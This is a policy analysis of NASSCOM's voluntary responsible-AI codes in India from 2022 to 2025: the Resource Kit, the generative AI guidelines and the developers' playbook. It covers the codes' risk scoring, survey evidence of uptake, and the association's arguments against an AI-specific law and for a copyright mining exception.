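# NASSCOM's case for voluntary self-regulation of generative AI in India

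## NASSCOM and its first AI toolkit, to 2022

The National Association of Software and Service Companies (NASSCOM) is the trade association of India's technology industry. Since 2022 it has published a series of voluntary codes on the responsible use of artificial intelligence: the Responsible AI Resource Kit in October 2022, guidelines for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in 2023, and a playbook for developers in 2024. NASSCOM has also argued against an AI-specific law in government consultations, and the codes put that position into practice. The Resource Kit, released some weeks before ChatGPT, deals with AI in general.

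### Whom NASSCOM speaks for

NASSCOM was founded in 1988. According to its *About Us* page, it had 397 members in 1995–96 and now has more than 3,000, in an industry worth about $254 billion. Its members account for more than 95% of the sector's revenue, according to *Nasscom*, a profile on data.org. In an interview with Deloitte, Debjani Ghosh, NASSCOM's president at the time of the toolkit, described the membership as the Indian firms that sell IT services worldwide (Wipro, HCL, TCS, Infosys), smaller Indian companies, start-ups, and foreign technology companies operating in India. NASSCOM also has a council for "global capability centres", the offices where foreign companies do their own engineering and back-office work. Its *What We Do* page lists policy advocacy as one of its functions.

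These members have different reasons to care about AI rules. The services firms depend on exports, which *Approach Document for India*, a paper for the government think tank NITI Aayog (Satish and Syal, 2021), put at $128.6 billion in 2019–20. Their clients are abroad, so foreign AI laws affect these firms whatever India does. Start-ups worry about cost, since compliance work can keep a small firm out of a market. Companies that operate in many countries complain of "commitment fatigue", a phrase Mohanty heard in interviews for a 2025 paper on AI self-regulation in India, and would rather show that they follow one global standard than adapt to each country's.

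The members share an interest in light rules at home, and they need customers to believe that Indian AI is safe to buy. Ghosh addressed the second need at the kit's launch by calling trust "the currency of business", as Kaushal (2022) reported in *Can Economics, Psychology students become AI scientist?* A voluntary code serves both interests, which largely explains why a trade association would write one.

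### Self-regulation, co-regulation and binding rules

Self-regulation means rules that firms adopt by choice and that no court or regulator can enforce. Co-regulation means rules that industry and government make or supervise together. Binding rules are duties that the state sets and backs with legal penalties.

Mohanty is a lawyer who used to lead public policy for Google in India, and he discloses that he consults for organisations with an interest in the subject. He gives five conditions for calling something self-regulation. Firms must be free to stay out. The rules must create no legal rights or obligations. Breaking them must carry no civil or criminal penalty, though an industry body may expel a member. The rules must be flexible enough to fit different firms and a changing technology. Industry leads, but government and civil society should take part because their presence makes the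 result more credible.

Infosys, Wipro and TCS have each adopted responsible AI principles, which are a clear Indian example of self-regulation. A less obvious example is the Telecommunication Engineering Centre's draft standard for rating the fairness of AI systems. The Centre is a government body, but Mohanty counts its standard as self-regulation because firms may ignore it. His test is whether anyone can compel a firm to comply, regardless of who wrote the rules.

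Mohanty gives no clear Indian example of co-regulation. The closest is the framework of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, for self-regulatory organisations in financial technology, under which industry bodies hold their members to a code and report periodically to the regulator. Mohanty classes such organisations as self-regulation, so the line between the two categories is not sharp. A clear example of binding rules is the circular that the Securities and Exchange Board of India, which regulates the securities markets, issued in May 2019 on how mutual funds must report the AI and machine-learning systems they offer or use.

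### The law a firm faced in 2022

India had no AI statute in 2022. A firm that used AI was accountable for it under laws that Parliament had written for other purposes. The main one was the Information Technology Act of 2000, the general statute on electronic records, online platforms and computer crime. CIO&Leader's *AI Governance*, a guide for technology executives, lists the Act and its 2021 rules as the source of duties on accountability, cybersecurity and content moderation. Personal data had weaker protection. A 2019 bill would have created a data protection authority and a "sandbox" in which firms could try out AI under relaxed rules, but it never became law, and Parliament did not pass the Digital Personal Data Protection Act until 2023.

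Regulators of individual industries used their existing powers to fill some of the gap, as with the securities circular. The National Digital Health Mission had taken on checking the reliability of medical AI through guidelines, and ran its own sandbox. The telecom regulator opened a consultation on AI in August 2022, and NASSCOM and its data protection affiliate, DSCI, replied that November in *Feedback to the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) Consultation Paper* (2022). Older law also applied to AI in unexpected places. The Code of Civil Procedure of 1908 requires judges to give reasons for each finding, and Satish and Syal infer from this that any system taking over judicial work would have to be explainable.

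On top of this patchwork sat a set of principles without legal force. NITI Aayog, which CeRAI, the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, describes as the government's apex policy think tank, published them in February 2021 and derived them from the Constitution. There are seven:

- safety and reliability;
- equality, so that people in the same relevant circumstances get the same treatment;
- inclusivity and non-discrimination, including by religion, caste and sex;
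- privacy and security of data;
- transparency, with records open to outside audit as far as possible;
- accountability of everyone who designs, develops or deploys a system;
- the protection and reinforcement of positive human values.

Satish and Syal's paper, which followed in August 2021, dealt with how to put the principles into practice. They recommended that regulation increase with the potential for harm. They thought the state should let firms regulate themselves where the risk was low, though self-regulation might still need supporting structures for accountability, transparency and complaints. They wanted the government to consider making responsible practices mandatory where a system could violate fundamental rights or was highly likely to do harm. They also wanted these practices to be mandatory for any AI the state bought. For private firms, they suggested internal ethics boards,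 self-assessment guides and external audits.

Fourteen months later, NASSCOM's kit supplied the self-assessment guide. The guide was meant for any firm and any level of risk, but it was not backed by the mandates that Satish and Syal had proposed for dangerous uses.

### Who built the Resource Kit

NASSCOM launched the kit on 11 October 2022. Gupta, in *Industry body Nasscom launches responsible AI hub and resource kit*, lists partners including Fractal Analytics (an Indian data analytics firm), Microsoft, the consultancy Deloitte, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and IBM Research. Two of these partners also had executives leading NASSCOM in 2022–23, with the chairperson coming from TCS and the vice-chairperson from Microsoft India, as Malik (2022) reported in *NASSCOM appoints TCS's Krishnan Ramanujam as chairperson*. The firms that wrote the kit would also be using it, so they knew how AI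 projects run but had an obvious interest in keeping its demands manageable.

Two of Fractal's contributors told INDIAai that the hard part was making one framework fit every industry, and that they tried to write for the analysts and developers who do the daily work. Sagar Shah expected new AI bills in the United States and elsewhere to affect Indian developers, and wanted to prepare them. He also wrongly called India the first nation to think about practising responsible AI. Satish and Syal had already described Singapore's advisory council and Australia's ethics framework the year before.

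The government supported the kit informally. Abhishek Singh, head of the National e-Governance Division of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), launched it. INDIAai, the portal that hosts it, is a joint project of MeitY, Singh's division and NASSCOM. According to OpenGov Asia, Singh thought the biggest challenge in India was to align business interests with the principles of responsible AI. He also thought the government would benefit from the kit in its own programmes, which stops well short of requiring suppliers to use it.

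Civil society had a smaller role, which was the kit's weak point under Mohanty's fifth condition. NASSCOM advertised that civil society would take part in the launch, and reported more than 90 people attending in person and 440 online. The speakers it listed came mostly from technology companies, consultancies and law firms, with one university academic and nobody from a consumer or digital rights group.

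### How a firm assesses itself

The kit has a governance framework for managers and a technical guide for the people who build systems. Its principles, as listed by OpenGov Asia, are close to NITI Aayog's, including the wording about positive human values. The kit's list adds explainability and compliance, and does not list equality separately.

The managers' part centers on NASSCOM's *Risk Identification and Assessment Tool*, which has three steps. In the first, a firm picks the risks that apply to its project from a library of 43. These range from biased training data and models that drift over time to unclear vendor contracts, staff who lose their skills, and the lack of any internal body to govern AI.

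Next it scores each risk. Likelihood runs from 1 to 5 in bands of about twenty percentage points, so that 1 means a probability of up to 20% and 5 means more than 80%. Impact also runs from 1 to 5, and is the highest score on any of seven measures: revenue, gross margin, recurring contract revenue, growth, regulatory non-compliance, brand, and information security. The risk score is the product:

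risk score = impact × likelihood

A score of 15 or more is high, 10 to 14 is medium, and below 10 is low. The firm also rates how quickly the risk would strike and how poorly prepared the firm is for it, but neither rating changes the score. Finally, the firm plots the results on a red, yellow and green heat map, with bubbles showing speed and vulnerability. Management then decides whether to continue, stop or watch the project.

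The weakness is the measure of impact. Nearly all seven measures record damage to the firm; only information security covers customers, and only their information and assets. A lender's model might, for example, unfairly turn down applicants from one district, which the library covers as risk 42, the unfair exclusion of people from services by opaque models. If the managers think this is likely, a 4, but expect little lost revenue and no publicity, so that no measure of impact goes above 2, the score is 8, a low risk. If a newspaper reports this and the brand measure rises to 4, the same model scores 16, a high risk, although nothing has changed for the applicants. Rare disasters also score low, since an event with the top impact score and a probability below 20% gets a 5.

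NASSCOM also lets each organisation define its own impact scales, and offers the cut-offs of 10 and 15 as an illustration for a firm with "a certain risk appetite". Under the tool, a high-risk project should be "discarded and/or closely monitored", so a firm can keep the project running under close monitoring and still be following the tool. The firm does not have to show its scores to NASSCOM, a regulator or the public at any step.

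### The technical guide

NASSCOM's *Responsible AI Architect's Guide* is more demanding and covers the effects on people more closely. It covers a project from the first idea through data collection, prototyping, testing and deployment to monitoring. At the start, developers are to write down the probability, nature and size of the effects on users and society. They check for three kinds of unfairness: a system may withhold opportunities such as jobs or loans, work worse for some groups (a voice assistant that fails on certain accents), or spread demeaning stereotypes. If they cannot fully remove a harm, they must plan a way for users to seek redress. The assessment may lead a company to postpone a product or hold back a feature.

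Later stages add datasheets, which record where data came from, and model cards, which describe what a model can and cannot do. Lawyers, data scientists and social scientists agree on metrics for a dashboard that flags any model that breaches a regulatory requirement. Testers examine whether the model does its task, whether it is biased against minorities and whether it withstands known attacks. NASSCOM calls for regular audits by both outsiders and the firm's own staff.

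The guide uses a bank's loan model as a worked example. The data scientist needs to understand how the model works overall, the loan officer needs the reasons for a particular recommendation, and the applicant needs to know what to change to get a better answer next time. The guide matches each person to a type of explanation technique.

Parts of the guide go further than one might expect from a trade association. NASSCOM wrote that concerns over bias, privacy and mass surveillance in facial recognition had made it important for industry to defer deployment and work with governments on regulating the risks. The guide relies on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation for data protection because India had no equivalent.

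### Self-regulation in practice

NASSCOM's *Responsible AI Hub* page describes the kit as an "openly accessible collection of self-regulation guidance and tools". Anyone may download it. A firm that skips the audits or scores its risks leniently breaks no law, and the kit includes none of the milder sanctions that Mohanty's definition would allow, such as expulsion from an industry body. The kit can give a willing firm a method and the industry a shared vocabulary, or "common lingo", as a NASSCOM representative put it at the launch.

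It is hard to tell how many firms were willing. A year later, NASSCOM surveyed 535 senior executives for *The State of Responsible AI in India 2023* (2023), with questions that drew on the kit's benchmarks and on the newer generative AI guidelines. About 30% rated their companies' practices as mature. The share was 43% among large enterprises but only 19% among start-ups. The true share is probably lower, because the respondents were rating their own companies and had answered a public call or attended NASSCOM events. Among the companies that called themselves mature, only 55% reported having an AI ethics board or committee. Some of the others may have had an equivalent under another name, but NASSCOM's library lists the lack of an internal governance body as risk 33.

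## What the generative AI guidelines and the developers' playbook ask, 2023 to 2024

NASSCOM released its Generative AI Guidelines in the first week of June 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. They list the responsibilities that researchers, developers and users of generative AI have to other people, and let each firm decide how to meet them. The Developer's Playbook, released in November 2024, provided much of the method through a checklist of risks for people who build any kind of AI system.

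### The guidelines of June 2023

Law.asia's *Nasscom releases guidelines to define AI frameworks* quotes the definition of generative AI as a technology that "can create artefacts such as image, text, audio, video" and mixtures of these. Frontline, an Indian news magazine, reported that the guidelines apply to anyone who researches, develops or uses such technology, regardless of the organisation's size or location.

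NASSCOM considered a wide range of possible harms. Haswani, in *NASSCOM Unveils Guidelines for Responsible Generative AI Practices*, lists misinformation, intellectual property infringement, privacy violations, the spread of bias, large-scale disruption of people's lives and livelihoods, environmental damage and cyberattacks. Fox Mandal's *NASSCOM Unveils Guidelines For Generative AI*, a law firm's summary, adds plagiarism in academic research. Many of these harms affect people outside the company, whom the Resource Kit's scoring tool had mostly left out.

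The duties differ by role. Researchers are to follow privacy norms and tell the public about their projects. According to an editorial in Business Standard, these disclosures cover a project's values, goals, motivations, methods, training data and tools.

Developers have the most responsibilities. They should assess risks and keep internal oversight of a system throughout its life, follow data protection and intellectual property rules when collecting training data, audit for harmful bias, and consider human and environmental well-being. They should also be able to explain a system's outputs and give people a way to complain when something goes wrong. Users have the fewest responsibilities, which are to obey a product's terms of service and not use it to spread disinformation or infringe other people's rights.

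The most demanding duty is public disclosure. Developers are to reveal the sources of their data and algorithms, along with technical details of how they built a system and what it cannot do. According to Fox Mandal, the technical details are limited to non-proprietary information, and Haswani reports an exception for legitimate concerns about public safety. Each firm decides what is proprietary, and developers of commercial models often treat the details of their training as trade secrets, so they could withhold much of the information the duty covers.

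The guidelines set out what NASSCOM calls "normative obligations", a phrase that Law.asia quotes. A firm ought to meet these obligations but faces no penalty if it doesn't. Some accounts of the guidelines nevertheless use words such as "must" and "mandatory".

The press mostly welcomed the guidelines. Business Standard said they would help set common standards and would need constant updating. Anivar Aravind, a public interest technologist in Bengaluru, told Frontline that it was good for the industry to write its own principles. He wanted more attention to the rollout, because India has limited data sets and a higher potential for bias. MediaNama's *NASSCOM issues guidelines on research, development and use of Generative AI* (2023) questioned how, "if at all", the various parties would implement the guidelines.

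Alkesh Kumar Sharma, the top civil servant at MeitY, urged the industry to embrace self-governance, Haswani reported. A month later Ashish Aggarwal, NASSCOM's head of public policy, gave an interview to Lele of Business Standard, which ran under a headline about firms coming forward to understand the guidelines. That was a sign of interest, but it didn't show that firms were following them.

### How the playbook works

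NASSCOM wrote the playbook with the law firm Anand and Anand. Abhishek Singh, the MeitY official who had launched the Resource Kit, wrote the foreword. NASSCOM (2024) said in its launch announcement that experts from industry, government, academia and civil society had reviewed the text. Most of the named contributors work for companies, including TCS, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Infosys. But unlike the speakers listed for the kit's launch, they include a researcher from the Centre for Internet and Society, a digital rights non-profit.

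NASSCOM's *The Developer's Playbook for Responsible AI in India* (2024) has three guides:

- one for discriminative models, which sort cases or predict outcomes, such as whether a borrower will repay;
- one for generative models;
- one for applications, the finished software that people build on either kind of model.

Each guide covers the same four stages of a system's life: conception; the collection, processing and use of data; design, development and testing; and deployment, monitoring and maintenance. Every stage has a list of risks, and every risk has "prompts", or short instructions to the developer. Unlike the Resource Kit's risk tool, the playbook has no scores or thresholds.

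The generative AI guide covers twelve risks. At conception, the model may not suit its context, or nobody may be accountable for it. At the data stage, the risks are breaches of privacy law, biased or dangerous outputs, unauthorised use of other people's data, and leaks. During design, developers may misuse another company's model or code, leave the system insecure, or fail to document it. After release, the risks are uncontrolled deployment and misuse by outsiders.

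Some of the prompts appear demanding. Developers are to "employ red teaming to identify model vulnerabilities from a security and ethical standpoint", which means attacking their own system. They are also to preserve "ultimate human control" through measures such as kill switches. The prompt on labelling is softer and calls for "reasonable efforts to implement technical mechanisms" that mark outputs as AI-generated.

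None of these prompts includes a measure of success, so a firm can say it has done red teaming whether its staff spent one afternoon trying to trick a model or it hired specialists for three months. For technical detail, NASSCOM links to outside resources such as CyberSecEval, Meta's set of security tests for language models.

The generative guide does not list unexplainable outputs as a risk, although the 2023 guidelines had stressed explainability. The guides for discriminative models and for applications both list this risk, and treat explanation as most important where fundamental rights, life or safety are at stake. NASSCOM gives no reason for the omission. Perhaps nobody can yet explain a large language model's answers reliably, which would leave the problem to whoever builds an application on the model.

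### A lender's chatbot, stage by stage

Suppose a lender in Pune wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about repayments in Hindi and Marathi. It licenses a general-purpose generative model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on past customer conversations. A Reserve Bank of India committee surveyed financial institutions for an August 2025 report and found that customer support was the most common use among their 583 AI applications, though most of the generative projects were still experiments.

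The lender is building an application, so it follows the application guide, whose prompts on data and security closely match those in the generative guide.

At the conception stage, the lender writes down the chatbot's purpose, which might include answering questions but not deciding on loans. It identifies who might benefit or be harmed, checks that the chatbot will suit the region's languages and laws, and decides which errors to measure, such as a wrong due date. It chooses a model after studying what the model's developer has disclosed about training data, limitations and test results, and decides which staff will supervise the chatbot. The DPDP Act does not require any of this planning.

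The Act matters most at the data stage, because the old conversations are full of personal data. CADE's *India issues detailed rules for implementing the Digital Personal Data Protection Act* lists notice, consent, security, breach reporting, retention and complaints among the subjects of the Act's rules, and NASSCOM's prompts cover all of them. The lender first asks whether the Act exempts the data because the customers made it public themselves, but they did not. It then asks whether training a chatbot is a "legitimate use" that needs no consent. The lender probably does need consent, because the customers wrote in about their loans.

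The lender must tell customers in a notice what data it wants and why, how they can withdraw consent, and how they can complain to the lender and to the Data Protection Board, which is to enforce the Act. The lender must also correct data on request, erase it once it has served its purpose, sign a contract with any company that processes data on its behalf, and take reasonable security measures. Other prompts at this stage, such as those on representative data, data catalogues and staff training, go beyond the Act.

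One prompt is weaker than the law it restates. When a customer withdraws her consent, the lender must stop using her data and erase it, unless another law requires the lender to keep it. If erasure is "technically infeasible", NASSCOM tells the developer to "register your constraints" for an internal assessor or an outside auditor. The Act makes no exception for technical difficulty. This matters for generative AI because a firm can delete a conversation from its files but cannot easily remove what a model has learned from it.

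During design and testing, the lender confirms that the model supplier's usage policy allows a lending chatbot. It tests for unfair treatment, perhaps by asking the same questions in Hindi and Marathi, and carries out red teaming. It ensures that staff can switch the chatbot off and arranges for a person to take over in high-risk cases. The DPDP Act requires little of this apart from the security of personal data. Some prompts restate other obligations, including licence terms, copyright and the standards of the Reserve Bank, which regulates the lender.

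At deployment, the lender opens the chatbot to a small group first and tells customers that they are talking to a machine. It watches for drift, the loss of accuracy as customers' questions move away from the training data, and prepares to withdraw the system if it fails. These steps are voluntary under the Act. The Act entitles a customer to a complaints procedure if the lender mishandles her personal data, but if the chatbot gives her the wrong due date and she pays a late fee, she has to rely on other laws or the lender's goodwill.

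### What happens if the lender skips a prompt

The playbook sets no consequence if the lender skips the red teaming. The lender does not report to NASSCOM, and its test records go to its own risk assessors or to auditors it chooses.

If the lender skips consent, the Act provides for penalties of up to Rs 250 crore (2.5 billion rupees) per breach, with a graded scale to protect small businesses, according to Deccan Herald. The government issued the rules that put the Act into operation only in November 2025, a year after the playbook, and Bar and Bench reported that the main duties would wait another eighteen months. Sharma's *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock* gives 13 May 2027 as the date they take full effect. The Board that will impose the penalties had no members as of 14 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India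 still without chairperson, members* (2026). In December 2026 the lender can therefore ignore both the red teaming and the consent prompts without a penalty under the Act.

Even so, firms prepare for a future legal duty in a way they may not for a voluntary prompt. State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, has already bought the software and hardware it needs to comply with the DPDP Act and aims to be ready by December, five months before the deadline, according to Business Standard's *SBI aims for DPDP compliance by December, ahead of May 2027 deadline* (2026).

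Labelling synthetic content, one of the playbook's voluntary prompts, has since become mandatory for intermediaries (roughly, online platforms that carry other people's content). The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that the duty comes from February 2026 amendments to the Information Technology Rules. A lender's own chatbot probably falls outside it.

### Limits that NASSCOM acknowledges

In the playbook's preface, NASSCOM warns developers not to read any prompt "in an absolute or rigid manner", since needs vary with the context. This is sensible advice for red teaming but bad advice for consent, where the law sets requirements. The playbook presents both kinds of prompt in the same form. Many of the privacy prompts name the DPDP Act, but those on security safeguards and breach notices do not, so a developer needs to know the law already to tell which prompts are optional.

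NASSCOM also accepts that some prompts may not apply to everyone. A developer who releases an open-source model may have no way to monitor what others do with it. The developer of a general-purpose model may be unable to foresee all its uses, and so may be unable to adapt it to local languages, cultures and laws. The playbook is also not meant as an "accountability framework" for dividing responsibility among the companies involved.

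If the Pune lender's chatbot misstates a repayment term in Marathi, the model's developer can cite the exception for general-purpose models, and the lender can blame the model. NASSCOM advises companies to settle their roles by contract, but a small lender has little power to negotiate with a large supplier, and the customer is not a party to the contract.

A similar problem arises inside the firm. NASSCOM defines a developer as a "natural person", meaning an individual rather than a company, and in one prompt it asks this person to check whether the company has a procedure for complaints about personal data. A programmer who finds that there is no procedure usually cannot create one.

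### What firms report about themselves

NASSCOM ran a survey of responsible AI in October and November 2023 and again two years later. This is the closest there is to evidence of uptake, but the reported results cover responsible AI in general and do not show how many firms use the guidelines or the playbook.

The 535 executives in the first survey came from 206 large enterprises, 64 small and medium-sized ones, and 265 start-ups, which NASSCOM defined as firms with annual revenue below Rs 100 crore. Each executive chose one of four levels for their company:

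- "matured", with responsible AI practices and policies in place (29%);
- "advancing", with formal steps under way (31%);
- "exploring", with basic awareness but no formal strategy (29%);
- "lagging", with no practices in place (10%).

The executives then answered nine self-assessment questions. NASSCOM does not print the questions, but its results cover nine subjects, including data protection, documentation, monitoring and liability. The executives had already chosen their maturity level, and NASSCOM describes no step in which their answers could change it. About 49% felt most confident about data protection, which NASSCOM attributed to clearer rules, although the DPDP Act was not yet in operation. Among firms that developed AI, 34% called themselves mature, compared with 18% of firms that only used it.

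The second survey, of 574 executives, took place a year after the playbook came out. The Tribune's *30% Indian businesses have responsible AI practices* and Analytics India Magazine's *60% AI-ready Firms Mature on Responsible AI, Gaps Persist* reported the results.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All businesses: mature | 29% | 30% |
| All businesses: taking formal steps | 31% | 45% |
| Large enterprises: mature | 43% | 46% |
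| Small and medium-sized enterprises: mature | 28% | 20% |
| Start-ups: mature | 19% | 16% |
| Banking, financial services and insurance: mature | 38% | 35% |
| Healthcare: mature | 21% | 18% |
| Mature businesses with an AI ethics board | 55% | 65% |

The share of mature businesses barely changed in two years, while the share taking formal steps grew by almost half. Fewer of the smaller firms called themselves mature in 2025 than in 2023, although The Tribune described them as "gaining ground". The drop among small and medium-sized enterprises could be due to chance, since the first survey reached only 64 of them. There is no sign here that a free checklist helped start-ups most, though one might expect it to. The 60% in Analytics India Magazine's headline refers only to businesses that were confident about scaling AI responsibly.

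Self-ratings can show how executives see their companies, and how that view differs between large and small firms. They are a poor guide to what the companies do, because "mature" may mean regular audits at one firm and a policy document at another. A firm that learns more about responsible AI may also raise its standards and rate itself lower, so ratings could stay flat despite some real improvement.

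The RBI committee's questions about specific practices give a better idea. Of the 127 financial institutions that reported using AI, 18% kept audit logs, 21% monitored for drift and 14% carried out regular audits. About 35% checked for bias and fairness, but only during development. In NASSCOM's survey later that year, 35% of businesses in banking, financial services and insurance called their practices mature. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but if they are at all alike, most financial firms that call themselves mature do not regularly audit their AI.

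## The argument against an AI-specific law, 2022 to 2025

NASSCOM's codes are voluntary, so the association also had to persuade the government not to replace them with binding rules. In replies to official consultations, it argued that India should apply its existing laws, look for gaps and amend the law where it finds them, and only then consider a "horizontal" law, meaning one statute for AI in every industry.

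### Existing law first

The telecom regulator, TRAI, asked in its 2022 consultation how to define AI, whether a common authority should check compliance, and whether India needed a new law. In their joint reply of 4 November 2022, NASSCOM and DSCI proposed that Parliament first pass a data protection law, which India then lacked. They said the government should next identify high-risk uses of AI, using one method of assessment for all industries, and check how far existing laws already dealt with them. It should then write a precise rule for any gap it found.

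The argument against an AI-specific law is that most of the harm people do with AI is already illegal, whatever tool they use. For example, the Information Technology Act and the criminal code already cover people who use deepfakes to impersonate someone. A second law covering the same conduct would add costs and create doubt about which rule applies. On this view, the government should enforce existing laws and legislate only where there are gaps.

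But a law against a harmful result helps only if the victim can prove what happened. If a lender's model unfairly rejects a loan applicant, she needs evidence, and the lender may have none if no law required it to test the model or keep records. These duties, which apply before anyone is hurt, are much of what an AI statute could add.

NASSCOM's order of work still holds despite this objection, because a review could find that a duty to test is missing. But nobody can conclude that India needs no AI law until that review is done. In 2022, NASSCOM and DSCI had "no final position" on whether their proposed coordinating office would need a new law, because they did not yet know where existing laws fell short. Three years later, the government's drafting committee still described a comprehensive review as urgent. The committee had already identified one possible gap. Doctors could learn the sex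 of a foetus by misusing AI models that read radiology images, and the law against sex selection might need changes to deal with this.

### Regulators who know their industries

NASSCOM and DSCI told TRAI that it was too early to set up an AI regulator, whether for telecoms or for the whole economy. NASSCOM had taken the same view in 2020, in comments to the Department of Telecommunications. It reasoned that AI systems do specific jobs, and that a credit-scoring model carries different risks from a tool for designing phone networks. Each regulator should therefore deal with AI in the field it knows, such as lending for the Reserve Bank and networks for TRAI. A central office would coordinate them and prevent duplication, which was a real concern because TRAI had counted 14 separate government initiatives on AI.

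The weak premise in NASSCOM and DSCI's argument is that developers in practice build AI for particular domains and not as "general-purpose" systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four weeks after they wrote this. The claim was doubtful even at the time, since TRAI had asked about GPT-3 in its consultation, and developers were already adapting that model to many tasks.

One general-purpose model can now answer a bank's customers, summarise a hospital's notes and sort job applications. If the model makes systematic errors in Marathi, the Reserve Bank can act against the bank, but it does not supervise the model's developer. The employer sorting applications may have no specialist regulator. A coordinating office can help regulators share information, but it cannot give them powers that none of them has.

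NASSCOM's argument therefore holds for lending, telecoms and other supervised industries, but not for the underlying models. It also concerns who should enforce the rules, which is separate from whether there should be a statute. Parliament could put common duties in one law and leave the Reserve Bank to enforce them against banks.

### Waiting for demonstrated harm

MeitY set up a subcommittee on AI governance on 9 November 2023, and its report came out on 6 January 2025, according to the Centre for Internet & Society. The subcommittee proposed general principles and a "whole-of-government" approach, in which ministries and regulators would work together. NASSCOM responded that the government should help the industry grow, mitigate "real and observable harms" and avoid prescriptive frameworks, according to a summary in the March 2025 issue of its *Public Policy Monthly Mailer*.

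Firms must spend money and time to meet every duty, and nobody can predict well how a new technology will go wrong. If the state regulates based on predictions, some of the duties it imposes will burden firms without preventing any harm. Duties should therefore be proportionate to harm that has occurred.

This test is stricter than the one NASSCOM and DSCI had put to TRAI, because it requires observable harm, and a risk can be serious before it has hurt anyone. They had warned against "over-regulation in anticipation", but they also wanted the government to identify high-risk uses in advance, with attention to safety, consumer rights and fundamental rights.

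The stricter test is flawed because harm becomes observable only if somebody looks for it. A rejected borrower may not know that a model was involved, and a lender that does not monitor its models has little to report. Few of the financial institutions in the Reserve Bank committee's survey monitored their models for drift. DSCI, which made its own submission on the subcommittee's report, wanted firms to report AI incidents voluntarily and without punishment, and wanted the public database to conceal which organisations had reported. DSCI's *Summary* defends this as a way to build trust, and firms probably will report more if they have nothing to fear. But under a voluntary system, there could be few reports because harm is rare or because firms keep quiet. The government could not tell which, so it could not use a low number as proof that it needs no rules.

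Proportionality is defensible if it means regulating in proportion to risk. DSCI itself favoured stricter oversight of high-risk AI and cited the European Union's AI Act as a precedent. Waiting for observed harm before regulating makes sense only if firms have a duty to look for harm and report it, which would itself be a binding rule.

### The cost of early rules

NASSCOM also complained that the subcommittee's report was out of date when it appeared in January 2025, because the subcommittee had finished the text in early 2024 and had not considered developments since then. A statute could become even more outdated.

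MeitY had already issued one quick rule that turned out badly. On 1 March 2024, it issued an advisory telling platforms to get its "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested" AI models to Indian users. The Singapore research institute ISAS (2024) reports that foreign technology firms objected sharply. MeitY replaced the advisory two weeks later because of its ambiguities, according to the law firm JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*.

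The draft labelling rules of 22 October 2025 were easier for the industry to criticise. They would have required a visible marker over at least 10% of any AI-generated image and a disclaimer during the first 10% of any AI-generated audio. NASSCOM and BSA, a trade group for software companies, asked for a more flexible approach in line with other countries' rules, according to BABL AI's *India’s Tech Industry Urges MeitY to Adopt Flexible Rules* (2025), which cites a report in The Economic Times. The industry also warned of the burden on smaller firms. DSCI supported the aim of curbing malicious synthetic content but expected unintended consequences.

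The general argument against an AI-specific law rests on two claims. The first is that a ten-person start-up may have to spend nearly as much as a large company to understand and meet a rule, which is a larger share of its money. The second is that AI changes faster than governments revise their rules. Detailed rules made early will therefore favour big firms and soon stop fitting the technology.

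This is a persuasive criticism of the 10% marker but a much weaker case against having any AI statute, because lawmakers can avoid both problems. They can put a general duty in the statute, such as telling people when content is synthetic, and leave the technical details to standards that are easier to change. They can also provide relief for small firms, as the DPDP Act does by letting the government exempt start-ups from some provisions. The absence of clear rules also hurts start-ups, which, unlike large companies, usually can't afford lawyers to work out how a law from 2000 applies to a language model.

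### Where NASSCOM wants a statute

NASSCOM accepts that last point when unclear law threatens developers. Indian copyright law has only narrow exceptions for using other people's work, and they may not cover training commercial AI models. In April 2025, NASSCOM held a closed-door meeting where AI developers, publishers and officials discussed, among other ideas, an explicit exception for text and data mining (the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of material). This exception would give developers and users of AI "legal certainty", according to the May issue of NASSCOM's *Public Policy Monthly Mailer* (2025).

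That month the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which is responsible for copyright, set up a committee that included members from NASSCOM. Most of the committee settled on a mandatory licence. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and authors could not refuse. In return, developers would pay a share of their global revenue from the resulting AI systems, at a rate fixed by a government-appointed committee. They would also owe royalties on systems they had already trained.

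NASSCOM dissented on 17 August 2025, and its proposal appears in DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), the working paper published that December. NASSCOM wanted a statutory exception for commercial and non-commercial mining, on condition of lawful access and good faith. Owners of freely accessible online works could opt out through a machine-readable signal, and owners of other works could opt out by contract. This was more moderate than the position of most technology companies the committee consulted, which wanted an exception with no opt-out. The think tank Takshashila also preferred an opt-out to the mandatory licence in its *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (2026).

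NASSCOM called compulsory royalties a "tax on innovation", according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Sharma (2025) reports in *Nasscom pushes back against DPIIT plan* that NASSCOM's formal dissent cited technical, economic and enforcement problems.

The majority replied that an opt-out works mainly for large publishers. A small creator may not know the option exists and cannot easily tell whether a developer has ignored it. Checking would require full disclosure of the training data, which the majority thought would burden developers and might expose trade secrets. This is a strong objection to NASSCOM's version of the exception. But the majority's licence also depends on developers disclosing information about their data, though in much less detail, and it gives authors no way to refuse.

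Developers face similar uncertainty over personal data, because it is unclear how far the "legitimate uses" that the DPDP Act allows without consent cover training. Participants raised the narrow scope of these uses in April 2025 at a privacy conference in Washington, where NASSCOM's Ashish Aggarwal spoke on the Act. DSCI had gone further in its submission on the subcommittee's report, telling the government that deleting data and withdrawing consent "may not be technically feasible" for advanced models. It suggested other protections, such as training methods that keep personal data on users' own devices.

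These positions are formally consistent with NASSCOM's general case, since a copyright exception and a clearer rule on training data would both be targeted amendments to existing law. But NASSCOM applied a different standard of evidence to them. It asked Parliament for a copyright exception in advance, while the Delhi High Court was still considering whether training infringes copyright, but it wanted evidence of real and observable harm before any rules to protect the public from AI.

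The data problem also weakens the argument from existing law. In 2022 NASSCOM and DSCI expected a data protection law to deal with several of the harms AI models cause consumers. India now has such a law, but DSCI doubts that two of its basic protections can work for advanced models.

### The guidelines of November 2025

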